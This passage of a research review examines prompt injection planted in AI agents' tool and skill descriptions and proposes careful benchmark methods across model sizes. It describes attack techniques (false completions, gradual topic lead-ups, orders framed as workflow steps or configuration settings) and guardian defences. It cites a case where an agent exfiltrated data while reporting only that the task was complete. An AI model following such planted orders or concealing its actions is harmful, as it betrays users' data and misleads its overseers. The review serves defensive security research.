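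| Sonnet 4.5 | Static guardian, Haiku 4.5 | 10.1% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 52.5% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Dynamic guardian, same model | 2.9% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Static guardian, same model | 5.0% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | None | 12.2% | 72.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Dynamic guardian, same model | 2.9% | 66.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Static guardian, same model | 2.9% | 67.0% |

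Both versions cut attacks by well over half in all three agents when the guardian was the same model as the agent. Usefulness fell by 4 to 7 points for DeepSeek and Nemotron, while Sonnet completed slightly more tasks than before. Fujinuma and colleagues treat the targeted warning as the most that any policy in the prompt could achieve. That claim is too strong, because the warnings come from Skill-Inject and include the vague ban on unapproved destinations.

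The guardian is told to explain the skill accurately and thoroughly, with no mention of security. Its explanations tend to leave out planted instructions, especially ones that are out of place. In one document skill, the static guardian dropped an instruction to add a claim that the Earth is flat. But 17.6% of the planted instructions remained after its rewriting, usually because they resembled normal working steps. In a spreadsheet skill, an instruction to give everyone access to the user's files had been clumsily added. The guardian rewrote it as a neatly numbered step, removing the untidiness that might have made a reader suspicious, and the agent followed it.

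The static guardian also removed legitimate content. It deleted all 150 supporting documents and tried to merge their contents into the main skill files. The presentation skill lost 58% of its text and the Word skill lost 52%, although simpler skills got longer. About half of the rewritten files still referred the agent to the deleted documents.

Attacks seldom got past the dynamic guardian when the agent asked it several narrow questions. When the agent asked for the complete documentation, the guardian could pass on the planted step with everything else. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of sessions with a single question and 2.9% of those with three or more, although the tasks may have differed too. This breakdown counts ten successful attacks in 139 cases, or 7.2%, but the main results list 12.9% for the dynamic guardian and 7.2% for the static one. The paper may have swapped the two figures,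 so it is unclear which guardian protected Sonnet better.

Fujinuma and colleagues also tried rewording the attacks, such as by translating the skill into Spanish or Japanese or presenting the malicious instruction as a configuration setting. They used 43 cases, chosen because rewording worked well on them. Without a guardian, the original wording succeeded in 55.8% of these cases, and at least one version succeeded in 81.4%. The static guardian reduced the second figure to 39.5%, and the dynamic guardian reduced it to 18.6%. Most of the new versions came from an automated search that tested them only on an agent without a guardian. An attacker who tuned the wording against the guardian itself might do better, as Sneh and colleagues' attacker did against paraphrasing. The dynamic guardian also interfered more with the agent's tasks in these cases, lowering task completion under the original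 attacks from 58.1% to 39.5%.

### Whether a small guardian is enough

Replacing Sonnet with the lower-tier Haiku as guardian kept 72% of the reduction in attacks in the dynamic version and 90% in the static version. Haiku may be good enough as a dynamic guardian, since the agent completed as many tasks as before. In the static version, however, task completion fell from 87.0% with Sonnet's rewrites to 76.0% with Haiku's, below the 80.0% without any guardian. Rewriting a long skill without damaging it seems to be harder for the model than removing the planted line.

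The experiment used only one pair of models from one company, and the agent was always Sonnet. It doesn't show whether an 8-billion-parameter guardian would work, or how much a large guardian would help a small agent, which is what someone running a small model would most want to know.

Fujinuma and colleagues did not test a policy that permits the extra step either, so they can't say how often a guardian removes a backup that the company wants. Neither guardian knows what the company has authorised. *SkillGuard* has each skill declare the permissions it needs and blocks any action outside them, so the model doesn't have to decide what is authorised. It reports that attack success fell by 14.7% for context-dependent instructions and 18.7% for obvious ones. A permission list helps only if someone checks what it grants, because a skill with permission to upload files can upload them to the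 wrong server.

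## Off-topic content in a description

Most planted instructions tested so far were written to look as if they belonged to the tool or skill that carried them. A description can also contain text that plainly doesn't belong there. A model might find such text easier to recognise as suspicious, or it might ignore it. The text could also make the model worse at the user's task without leading it to do anything the user didn't want.

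### Off-topic in relation to what

Off-topic text can be unrelated to the tool, to the user's task, or to both. For example, an instruction to log every forecast is relevant to a weather tool but not to a user who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella. A passage on the history of the barometer contains no instruction to follow, so it can only distract the model.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies planted instructions as on-topic or off-topic relative to the user's task. If the user wants a summary of an invoice, an instruction to report a lower total is on-topic, and an instruction to write an advertisement is off-topic. The boundary depends on how broadly topics are defined. The paper treats booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although both are travel, and a test with broader topics would count more attacks as on-topic.

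A model can ignore off-topic text, mention it to the user and carry on, refuse to use the tool, or follow the text. It can also do the user's task worse, for example by choosing the wrong tool. Attack success rates don't show which of the other responses occurred. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, some Claude agents refused because the instruction had nothing to do with the task.

### Bare orders moved into descriptions

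A small comparison in MCPTox seems to show that off-topic instructions fail in tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues took planted instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool outputs, and moved them into the descriptions of tools on a malicious server. They tested only one model, Qwen3 8B.

| Qwen3 8B | Descriptions written for MCPTox | Orders from InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
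| Reasoning on | 41.8% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning off | 14.0% | 0.0% |

The InjecAgent orders state only an action, without a trigger or a justification. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that, without a trigger, such an order loses its prominence in a description. There it is one fixed entry among many, whereas in a tool's output it is the newest text in the context. *MCP-ITP* later treats a steep drop of this kind as a general property of earlier injection methods, but a result from one 8B model doesn't establish that and can't show any effect of size.

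An order in a tool output can work without a trigger or a justification. *TopicAttack* (2025) tested 510 InjecAgent cases in tool outputs, where the bare orders succeeded 98.0% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, 97.1% with the 405B version, 85.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 50.8% with GPT-4.1. The models and software were different from those in the Qwen3 8B test, so comparing the results is not a fair test of whether the order's location matters.

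Other results make it unlikely that models generally overlook descriptions. Syed and Yasaei found that orders worked much more often in descriptions than in outputs. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) placed an order to downgrade a security protection in a tool's description and kept the retrieved document harmless. Agents followed the order in 40 of 40 runs on both models tested.

The same paper shows that an order can have a success rate of zero because the model never received it. The researchers also put the order in a server's general instructions, a separate metadata field. It never worked with one client, which did not pass that field to the model. When they changed the client to pass the field, the order worked in 40 of 40 runs on both models.

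Similarly, the rates in MCPTox may be near zero simply because the servers' tools could not carry out the orders from InjecAgent. An attack there counts only if the model uses one of the server's legitimate tools, and the paper reports no check that those tools could do what was ordered. For example, one order is to give someone access to a smart lock, which no model could do on a server without a tool for locks.

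The comparison therefore changes at once the trigger, the justification, the fit with the user's request and perhaps the availability of the right tool. The results for MCPTox's own templates help separate some of these factors. Function hijacking with an implicit trigger involves an instruction to take an action unrelated to the user's request, while parameter tampering changes a call the user wanted. Both include a trigger and a justification. In the plain-text versions, Qwen3 8B without reasoning followed 1.7% of the unrelated instructions and 22.8% of the related ones. With reasoning, it followed 18.5% and 46.8%.

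Unrelated orders nearly always failed when reasoning was off, even when they included a trigger and a justification, so a missing trigger is at best part of the explanation. All four Qwen3 sizes followed the related orders more often than the unrelated ones, by 7 to 28 points depending on size and reasoning mode, and the gap did not grow or shrink steadily with size. Relevance to the task may explain this difference between the templates, but difficulty may too, because changing one argument is easier than making an additional call.

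### Leading up to an order gradually

*TopicAttack* tested whether a model is more likely to follow an inserted instruction when the text leads up to it gradually. The model answers a question using a document that ends with an unrelated instruction, such as one to promote a product or a phishing site. In the abrupt version, the instruction comes directly after the document's original text. In the gradual version, an invented conversation comes first and moves over five exchanges from the document's subject towards the instruction's.

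The table gives attack success rates for 900 cases. "False completion" means the planted text first falsely implies that the user's question has already been answered, then abruptly gives the order. The last column shows the rates when the application repeats the user's request after the document as a defence.

| Model | Abrupt | Abrupt, false completion | Gradual | Gradual, request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
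| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 84.7% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 85.8% | 96.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 91.4% | 97.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7% | 60.0% | 96.8% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 70.7% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 35.3% | 74.9% | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.6% | 93.8% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 60.4% |
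| GPT-4.1 | 28.6% | 63.4% | 100.0% | 61.9% |

In all three open families, larger models followed fewer abrupt orders. With Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 64.4% at 8 billion parameters to 22.7% at 405 billion. The gradual version removed this advantage, although its rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference. When the application repeated the user's request, the largest Llama 3.1 and the larger Qwen2 again did better than the smaller models in their families, but the larger Llama 3 did worse.

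This is some evidence that larger models better resist an order that is obviously out of place, at least among models from 2024 and 2025, but it comes from documents, not tool descriptions. The advantage also didn't carry over to the InjecAgent cases, where the two large Llama 3.1 models followed nearly all the abrupt orders. That part of the study included no open models below 70 billion parameters, so it can't show whether smaller ones would have done worse.

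Besides changing the topic, the gradual version is longer, includes the false completion, and ends with a reminder to follow only the planted order. On a second set of questions, with the user's request repeated, the gradual version succeeded 72.7% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded 46.8% of the time without the reminder, while an abrupt order after a false completion succeeded 26.0% of the time. The reminder thus accounts for more than half of the gradual version's advantage over the abrupt order in that test.

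### Orders close to the user's task

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, changed the attacker's goal rather than the text leading up to it. Suppose the user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An unrelated order would be to print a slogan, while a related one would be to give the starting time as 11 a.m. Gong and colleagues wrote such orders for ten sets of language tasks and two agent benchmarks. Some were meant to produce an incorrect answer and others a harmful one, such as an announcement that reveals a private phone number.

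The next table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded in the language tasks.

| Model | Unrelated order | Related, incorrect result | Related, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
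| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

Every model followed related orders more often than unrelated ones, including Meta-SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist injections. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, unrelated orders succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases, and related orders with an incorrect result succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4%. Most of the published examples give no reason for the order, so a related order apparently doesn't need one to work.

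But the related orders also involve smaller steps. A model might be less wary of changing a starting time than of sending the user to a fraudulent site. Consistent with this, related orders succeeded less often when their results were harmful than when they were merely incorrect. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't show that topical fit helps an attacker with a fixed goal. They didn't test a series of models of different sizes, and all the orders were in documents or tool outputs.

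Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases to make the orders on-topic. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna without an added defence, but seven of the 40 rewritten ones (17.5%) did. The rewriting also made each order conditional and limited it to changing the content of a call or answer, so topic alone may not explain the increase. The researchers had chosen Luna partly because it resisted all the original attacks, so its rate could only stay the same or rise.

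Only *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) keeps the unwanted action the same while changing how it relates to the task. In a matched example, the model identified the instruction as an injection when it openly replaced the task, but carried out the same action when the text presented it as a minor step in the user's workflow. The researchers say such examples don't show how often this happens or prove that a connection to the task is enough for an attack to succeed.

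### Irrelevant text that asks for nothing

Irrelevant text can also make a model less accurate even when it contains no instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems. The accuracy of models at the time fell sharply, although telling them to ignore irrelevant information helped.

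Later work suggests that text resembling the task is the most distracting. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) compared related, irrelevant and random passages. Irrelevant and random passages slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in most of the models, but not in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Related passages could help. For example, a sentence about the language of Russia made it clearer what kind of answer a question about the language of Argentina required.

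Related text is less helpful when a model can mistake it for the answer. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), useless distractors that were more similar to the question lowered accuracy and made reasoning models write more before answering. Longer distractors did not have the same effect on output length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) gave a model 50 distracting items along with the one it had to find. Accuracy was 100% when none of them was easy to confuse with the target, 67% when one was, and 33% when two were. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the drops are large.

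This evidence suggests that two paragraphs about the barometer would harm a weather lookup less than two paragraphs about a similar weather tool with different parameters. This is an inference, because none of these experiments put the text in a tool description.

### Irrelevant tools and model size

Agents often have many tools in context that the current task doesn't need. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), when no tool was relevant, leading models correctly called none in 80.2% of cases on average. Error rates for open models were as high as 37.5%, but comparing open and closed models doesn't show the effect of size.

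*ToolMATH* (2026) gave models mathematics problems with the right tools, with five distractor tools added, or with the distractors alone. Across these conditions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 57.9% to 55.3% and then to 49.8%. Much of the drop in the last condition could come from losing the right tools rather than from the distractors. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 lost at most 0.6 points, but they could solve nearly all the problems without help. With only distractors available, GPT-5 called a tool in 0.3% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 67.2%. GPT-4o-mini is older as well as smaller, so its result may reflect either its age or its size.

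The effect of model size is less clear within one model family. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on arithmetic problems in a base version and four versions with different distractors. With tools, the 4B model was much less accurate than the 32B model, but the distractors did not lower its average. It scored 51.2% on the base version and averaged 52.3% on the other four, while the 32B model went from 77.6% to 75.3%. Without tools, the distractors did lower the 4B model's accuracy, from 91.0% to an average of 84.1%.

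The paper concludes that distractors can make tool use vulnerable. Its figures don't support this well, because tools lowered the 4B model's accuracy more on the base version (about 40 points) than on the version with distractors (about 32 points). The paper also put the distractors in the problems rather than in the tools' descriptions.

As with text, similar tools may be a bigger problem than irrelevant ones. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library from 100 to 500 tools lowered accuracy in some set-ups. It attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two calculators with slightly different assumptions, which can push the right tool out of the search results or confuse the model after the search.

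### A proposed two-by-two test

A proposed experiment would separate relevance from justification by changing the user's request while keeping the planted order and the tools the same.

Suppose a weather tool's description tells the model to copy each forecast to a shared note. The copying is harmless in a test environment, and neither user in the table asks for it.

| User's request | Order with a neutral sentence | Order with a justification |
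|---|---|---|
| Save tomorrow's forecast in my private note (on-topic) | A | B |
| Tell me whether it will rain tomorrow (off-topic) | C | D |

The neutral sentence should be as long as the justification, so that length doesn't differ between the columns. If relevance matters, the success rates in A and B should be higher than those in C and D. If justification matters, B should be higher than A, and D higher than C. The two could also interact:

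interaction = (B − A) − (D − C)

A negative result would mean that a justification helps an off-topic order more than an on-topic one, perhaps because the justification connects the off-topic order to the task.

Testing the explanation in MCPTox would require running the experiment once with a stated trigger and once without. If the InjecAgent orders failed because they lacked a trigger, all four rates should be near zero without one and rise when one is added, including in C.

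The on-topic request might also make the unwanted action easier, because the model is already writing a note. A control could test whether the model can perform the action equally well with both requests by having the user directly ask for the shared note alongside each one. A further condition could replace the order with irrelevant text that asks for nothing, to measure how often the model still completes the user's task.

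No published study appears to have run this test across model sizes. The results for abrupt orders in *TopicAttack* suggest that larger models would follow fewer of the orders in C than smaller models would, and that the difference would be smaller in A and B. But those results come from tests on documents and may not hold for tool descriptions.

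## How to test whether a smaller model is more easily misled

A fair test varies only the size of the model and the text of the description. No published study appears to do this for all four kinds of misleading text. But most parts of the method already exist, and recent critiques of prompt-injection benchmarks show what goes wrong when a test leaves one out.

### One case in four versions

Suppose a user asks for Friday's weather in New York, and the model has three tools. get_weather takes a location and returns current conditions. get_forecast takes a location and a date, and its description is accurate. read_calendar opens the user's calendar. The model should call only get_forecast. Only the description of get_weather changes between versions of the test.

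| Version | What the get_weather description contains | Sign that it misled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Current conditions for a location | None (wrong calls here are ordinary errors) |
| False | Forecasts for any day, although the tool has no date parameter | Reports current conditions as Friday's forecast |
| Plausible instruction | A requirement to read the calendar before any weather lookup | Calls read_calendar |
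| Off-topic | The history of the barometer | Fails the task more often than with the honest version |

In the false version, the missing date parameter gives the model a contradiction to notice before the call.

The honest version shows how often a model makes the same mistakes without being misled. If a small model reads the calendar in 6% of honest runs and in 30% of runs with the instruction, the instruction accounts for only 24 of those 30 percentage points. Padding the shorter versions with true details about units and update times ensures that the versions don't also differ in length. Testing an off-topic *order* requires more conditions, such as those in the two-by-two test proposed earlier.

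### Running the comparison

1. Choose a family of dense models that one company released together, in at least four sizes.
2. Write about 400 cases in all four versions, with the same tools in the same order for every model.
3. Check that each description reaches the model, that the user's task is possible, and that the available tools can perform the unwanted action.
4. Run every version three times at each size, with the same software and settings.
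5. In separate runs with the honest description, have the user openly ask for the unwanted action.
6. Repeat the whole comparison in other model families.

Testing one family of four model sizes requires 19,200 runs in the main test and 4,800 with open requests. That is feasible, since *INFUSE* covers 41,824 attack runs on 19 models.

The checks in step 3 are easy to skip because a faulty test still produces believable numbers. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audits a benchmark that did not deliver most of its attack texts. This happened because the software inserted a text only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases, and it gave no error message otherwise. The corrected software stops if it can't place the text, or if the text is somewhere the user's task would never lead the agent to look. The audit has a single author and covers one unnamed benchmark, so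 it doesn't show how common such faults are.

A test can give every model the same tools and still let each model choose which ones to use. Agent Security Bench, an older benchmark, added the attacker's tools to the set that the agent had picked for each step, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, let the agent choose freely from a list that still included those tools, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

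It also helps to check that the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. It adapts an earlier method by Kaplan that also included changes with a known effect, which a working test should detect. Comparing a model with itself matters because its results can differ between two evaluations by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026).

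### Noticing, acting and being able to act

The researcher needs three separate records for each case to show why a small model failed to follow an instruction, because a single success rate can't show the reason.

| Noticed the problem | Took the unwanted action | Did it when openly asked | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The model resisted |
| No | No | Yes | It overlooked the text or gave it little weight |
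| No | Yes | Yes | The text misled it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It recognised the problem and acted anyway |
| No | No | No | The case can't measure resistance |

Noticing is the hardest of the three to measure. A warning in the reply or visible reasoning is good evidence that the model noticed the problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't. Asking the model whether the description looks suspicious gives a clearer answer, but the question also warns the model, so it belongs in a separate run. The final reply can also leave out what the agent did. In the only attack that succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6 Terra in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task was complete.

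The same study tests basic ability with ten trivial tool tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B produced no valid tool call in any of them, so the paper treats its resistance to attacks as unmeasurable rather than good. Gemma 4 12B produced valid calls in all ten, although an earlier report had concluded that it couldn't use tools. That conclusion was based on errors that occurred because the earlier test required files and records missing from its environment.

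Ten trivial tasks can rule out a model that never calls tools, but they can't show that a model could carry out a particular attack. Asking the model openly for the same action is a better check. The action should be harmless, such as reading an invented calendar, because a model might refuse an openly harmful request that it could easily carry out. Even then, the check only shows ability under favourable conditions, because the user states the action plainly, while the misleading tool description mixes it with other text.

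### Three ways to score a run

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks of tool calls or the environment's state. These checks are easy to run and repeatable, but their errors can differ between small and large models.

**Matching the tool call** means checking whether the model called a specific tool with specific arguments. The arguments are essential. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored the same 258 attack runs twice. Counting any use of the attacker's chosen tool gave a success rate of 21.7%, while also checking the arguments gave 1.2%. The first method misjudged 53 runs because the user's own task often needed the same tool. In the weather example, calling read_calendar would be correct if the user had asked about the weather on the day of a dentist's appointment.

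Matching arguments, by contrast, misses a model that does what the attacker wants by another route or misspells the attacker's address. It also needs cases with a precise target. Syed and Yasaei could write such checks for only 379 of the 485 publicly released MCPTox cases, because the others describe the expected behaviour too loosely, for example as revealing system information.

**Inspecting a sandbox** means comparing files, messages and records before and after the run, as in MCP-TDP. This catches harm by any route, including through a script that the model ran without reading. It can miss actions that change nothing, such as reading a private file, unless the sandbox logs them. It also misses failed attempts. If a small model tries to send out a file but gets the path wrong, the sandbox shows no harm, even though the description misled the model.

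A sandbox check can also be too strict. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must send a colleague a summary, and the check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary and a second message fails. Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such checks and moved attack texts that had overwritten information the user's task required. GPT-4o then completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%, with no change to the model.

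**Using a model as judge** is the most flexible method, and often the only practical one for deciding whether a reply contains a warning, but judges make mistakes. Syed and Yasaei used a model judge for their chat condition without tools, and one of the two authors labelled a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the 48 replies with a definite label, the judge's verdicts matched the author's on all 22 failed attacks but missed 6 of the 26 successful ones. At that miss rate, a true success rate of 39% would be measured as 30%. Because the sample is small, the share of successful attacks the judge detects could be anywhere from 58% to 89%.

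This kind of error distorts the comparison most when it differs by model size. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 40%. If the judge detects 77% of successes in the large model's polished replies and 95% in the small model's blunter ones, the measured rates are 31% and 38%. The 7-point gap would look like an effect of model size. People should therefore label a sample from every model, rather than one sample from the whole test.

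The three methods work best together. The tool call shows what the model tried to do, the sandbox shows what happened, and the judge can look for signs that the model noticed the description was misleading.

### What to do with invalid outputs

Small models are more likely to produce outputs that software can't read as a tool call. Suppose a small model and a larger model each run 100 times. The small model gives 40 invalid outputs and carries out the unwanted action in 18 of the remaining 60 runs. The larger model gives 2 invalid outputs and carries out the action in 26 of the remaining 98.

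| Model | Successes | Invalid outputs | Share of all runs | Share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 | 40 | 18% | 30% |
| Larger | 26 | 2 | 26% | 26.5% |

The small model looks safer when successes are counted as a share of all runs, but more easily misled when they are counted as a share of valid outputs. The share of all runs is a better estimate of how often harm will occur if someone uses the model as it is. The share of valid outputs is a closer measure of how easily text misleads the model, but it assumes that the 40 invalid runs would have had the same success rate as the 60 valid ones. If all 40 had been valid, the total number of successes could have been anywhere from 18 to 58.

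Invalid outputs probably cluster in cases with long contexts or complicated calls, so leaving them out would give the small model an easier test than the large one. Comparing the models only on cases where both gave valid outputs removes this advantage, but it leaves fewer cases, and the result applies only to cases the small model can handle.

In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing successful attacks by valid outputs because, they note, some agents give many invalid ones. They don't publish the number of valid outputs for each model, so readers can't work out the share of all runs in which an attack succeeded, or check how much the choice of denominator matters for the smallest models. A study should report successful attacks, valid outputs and total runs for each model size. It can also use software to restrict every model to well-formed tool calls,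 which prevents many formatting failures but not badly chosen arguments.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose now that every output is valid and that a plausible instruction succeeds in 42 of 100 cases with a small model and 30 of 100 with a large one. If the two models had faced separate sets of cases, the usual 95% interval for the difference would be

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

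where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The difference is 12 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 25, so the result is compatible with no difference at all or with a very large one. With 400 cases each and the same rates, the interval is about 5 to 19. Four times as many cases make it half as wide.

A test needs about 250 cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 42%. To detect a difference between 30% and 35%, it needs about 1,400. Many of the published gaps between model sizes are no larger than five percentage points, and many of the tests have far fewer cases.

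The formula above relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve approximately. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked this approximation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. A more careful method they mention for comparing two models also gives about −1 to 25 in the example above, so the approximation makes little difference there.

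The usual confidence interval fails badly when an attack never succeeds, because it has no width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, among other methods. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports a corrected result of no successes in 43 attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, for which the Wilson interval is 0% to 8.2%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, with one success in 43, it is 0.4% to 12.1%. These results don't show which model is more resistant.

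### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running each case several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, it is better to add new cases than to run the same ones again.

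Miller also warns against treating related answers as independent. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

This affects one of the few size comparisons in the evidence on tool descriptions. Syed and Yasaei always had the models pick the most likely next token, so their three runs of each case would often be nearly the same. For GPT-OSS 120B, they report a score of +10.5 points with an interval of 3 to 18. The formula above gives that interval if all 294 runs in each placement count as independent. If the three runs of each case always agreed, the interval would be about −3 to 24, before any gain in precision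 from comparing the same cases. The claim that this model gives more weight to tool descriptions than to the user's message is therefore less certain than the reported interval suggests.

### Why the same cases need a paired test

Some cases are more persuasive than others for almost any model. If a small and a large model face the same cases, a *paired* test can remove this shared variation by comparing them case by case. Suppose that the 42 and 30 successes above came from the same 100 cases, and that they overlapped like this:

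| | Large model misled | Large model not misled |
|---|---|---|
| Small model misled | 25 | 17 |
| Small model not misled | 5 | 53 |

The 78 cases in which both models did the same thing don't show which is more easily misled. In the other 22, the text misled only the small model 17 times and only the large one 5 times. If both models were equally easy to mislead, each of these 22 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. The 95% interval for the 12-point difference is about 3 to 21 points if the analysis pairs the models' results by case, and −1 to 25 if it doesn't.

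The gain from pairing depends on how many successes the two models share. If they had shared only 13, roughly the number expected by chance, the paired interval would again be about −1 to 25. Other researchers can't work out the overlap from published success rates, so they can run a paired test only if a study releases the result of every case.

If each model runs each case three times, a researcher can average each model's results on a case and then take the difference between the two averages. Miller gives the standard error for such differences. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of this paired comparison because the usual intervals are too narrow.

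### The same ten models on two test sets

Even a precise result may not hold beyond the cases in one test. Syed and Yasaei ran ten models on both their own 50 tool-poisoning cases and the 379 MCPTox cases they could score.

| Model | Own poisoning cases | MCPTox cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 72.7% | 11.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 54.7% | 5.3% |
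| DeepSeek V3 | 53.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.3% | 1.8% |
| GLM 4.6 | 43.3% | 8.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.0% | 3.7% |

The rates range from 16% to 73% on the first set and from 1.8% to 20.8% on the second. A rate of 20% would be among the lowest on the first set and among the highest on the second, so a model's rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

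The order of the models is somewhat more consistent between the two sets. The *rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.62. But with only ten models, its 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be almost zero or very strong. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, almost the same size, are less than 2 points apart on the first set, but on the second, the attacks succeeded eleven times as often against Qwen.

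GPT-OSS 120B did slightly worse than GPT-OSS 20B on Syed and Yasaei's own cases, but about 6 points better on the MCPTox cases. A researcher who ran only one of the two sets could have reported that the larger model did better or that it did worse, depending on the set.

Syed and Yasaei attribute the lower rates on MCPTox to its realistic tools and names, whereas their own cases use a generic list of 16 tools and more conspicuous targets. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues measured 56.5% for DeepSeek V3 on MCPTox, while Syed and Yasaei measured 10.6%. The two studies used different software, different subsets of the cases and different ways of deciding whether a call matched the planted instruction, and they may have used different versions of the model. All of these affect the absolute rate.

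### What else differs between small and large models

Choosing models from one family removes many differences, but not all. A company may train its small models partly on the outputs of a large one, or give them less practice with tools. Training for tool use strongly affects how models weigh instructions from different sources, so a researcher should record what is known about it for each size, not just for the family. Models from different generations don't belong in the same comparison, because newer training data may include attacks like those being tested.

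The reasoning setting should be the same for every model size, and ideally each model gets one full run with reasoning on and another with it off. A limit on output length can interfere with this comparison. Syed and Yasaei allowed 1,024 tokens per response, and a model that reasons at length might reach that limit before it calls a tool. For mixture-of-experts models, the results should include both total and active parameter counts, and a trend that appears with only one of them is weak evidence. Dense models avoid this problem because they have only one count.

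*Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, often so that people can run the model on their own computers. If a test compares an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits with a 70-billion-parameter model at full precision, any difference could come from size or compression. The simplest control is to run every size at the same precision, then run one of them at both precisions. Syed and Yasaei accessed all ten models through one commercial service and don't report the precision.

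The choice of attacks can also favour one model size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune the fixed texts in MCPTox against any particular defence. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) notes that stronger or adaptive attackers often expose weaknesses that a single attack configuration hides. Bhagwatkar and colleagues demonstrated this with two defences in AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat. They began with a standard attack, moved to more deceptive templates where it failed, and then had a language model revise the text using feedback from the defence. With a defence called PromptArmor, the share of successful attacks rose from 8% after the first stage to 75.5% after the third. With their own filter, it rose from zero to 30%, although the paper's abstract describes the filter's security on existing benchmarks as perfect.

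A test of model size could tune a separate set of misleading tool descriptions against each size, with the same number of attempts, and then run every set on every size. If the small model is more easily misled only by descriptions tuned on small models, the attacker's preparation explains part of the difference. It is also worth running a fixed set of descriptions that weren't written for any of the models, to see how each size responds without that preparation.

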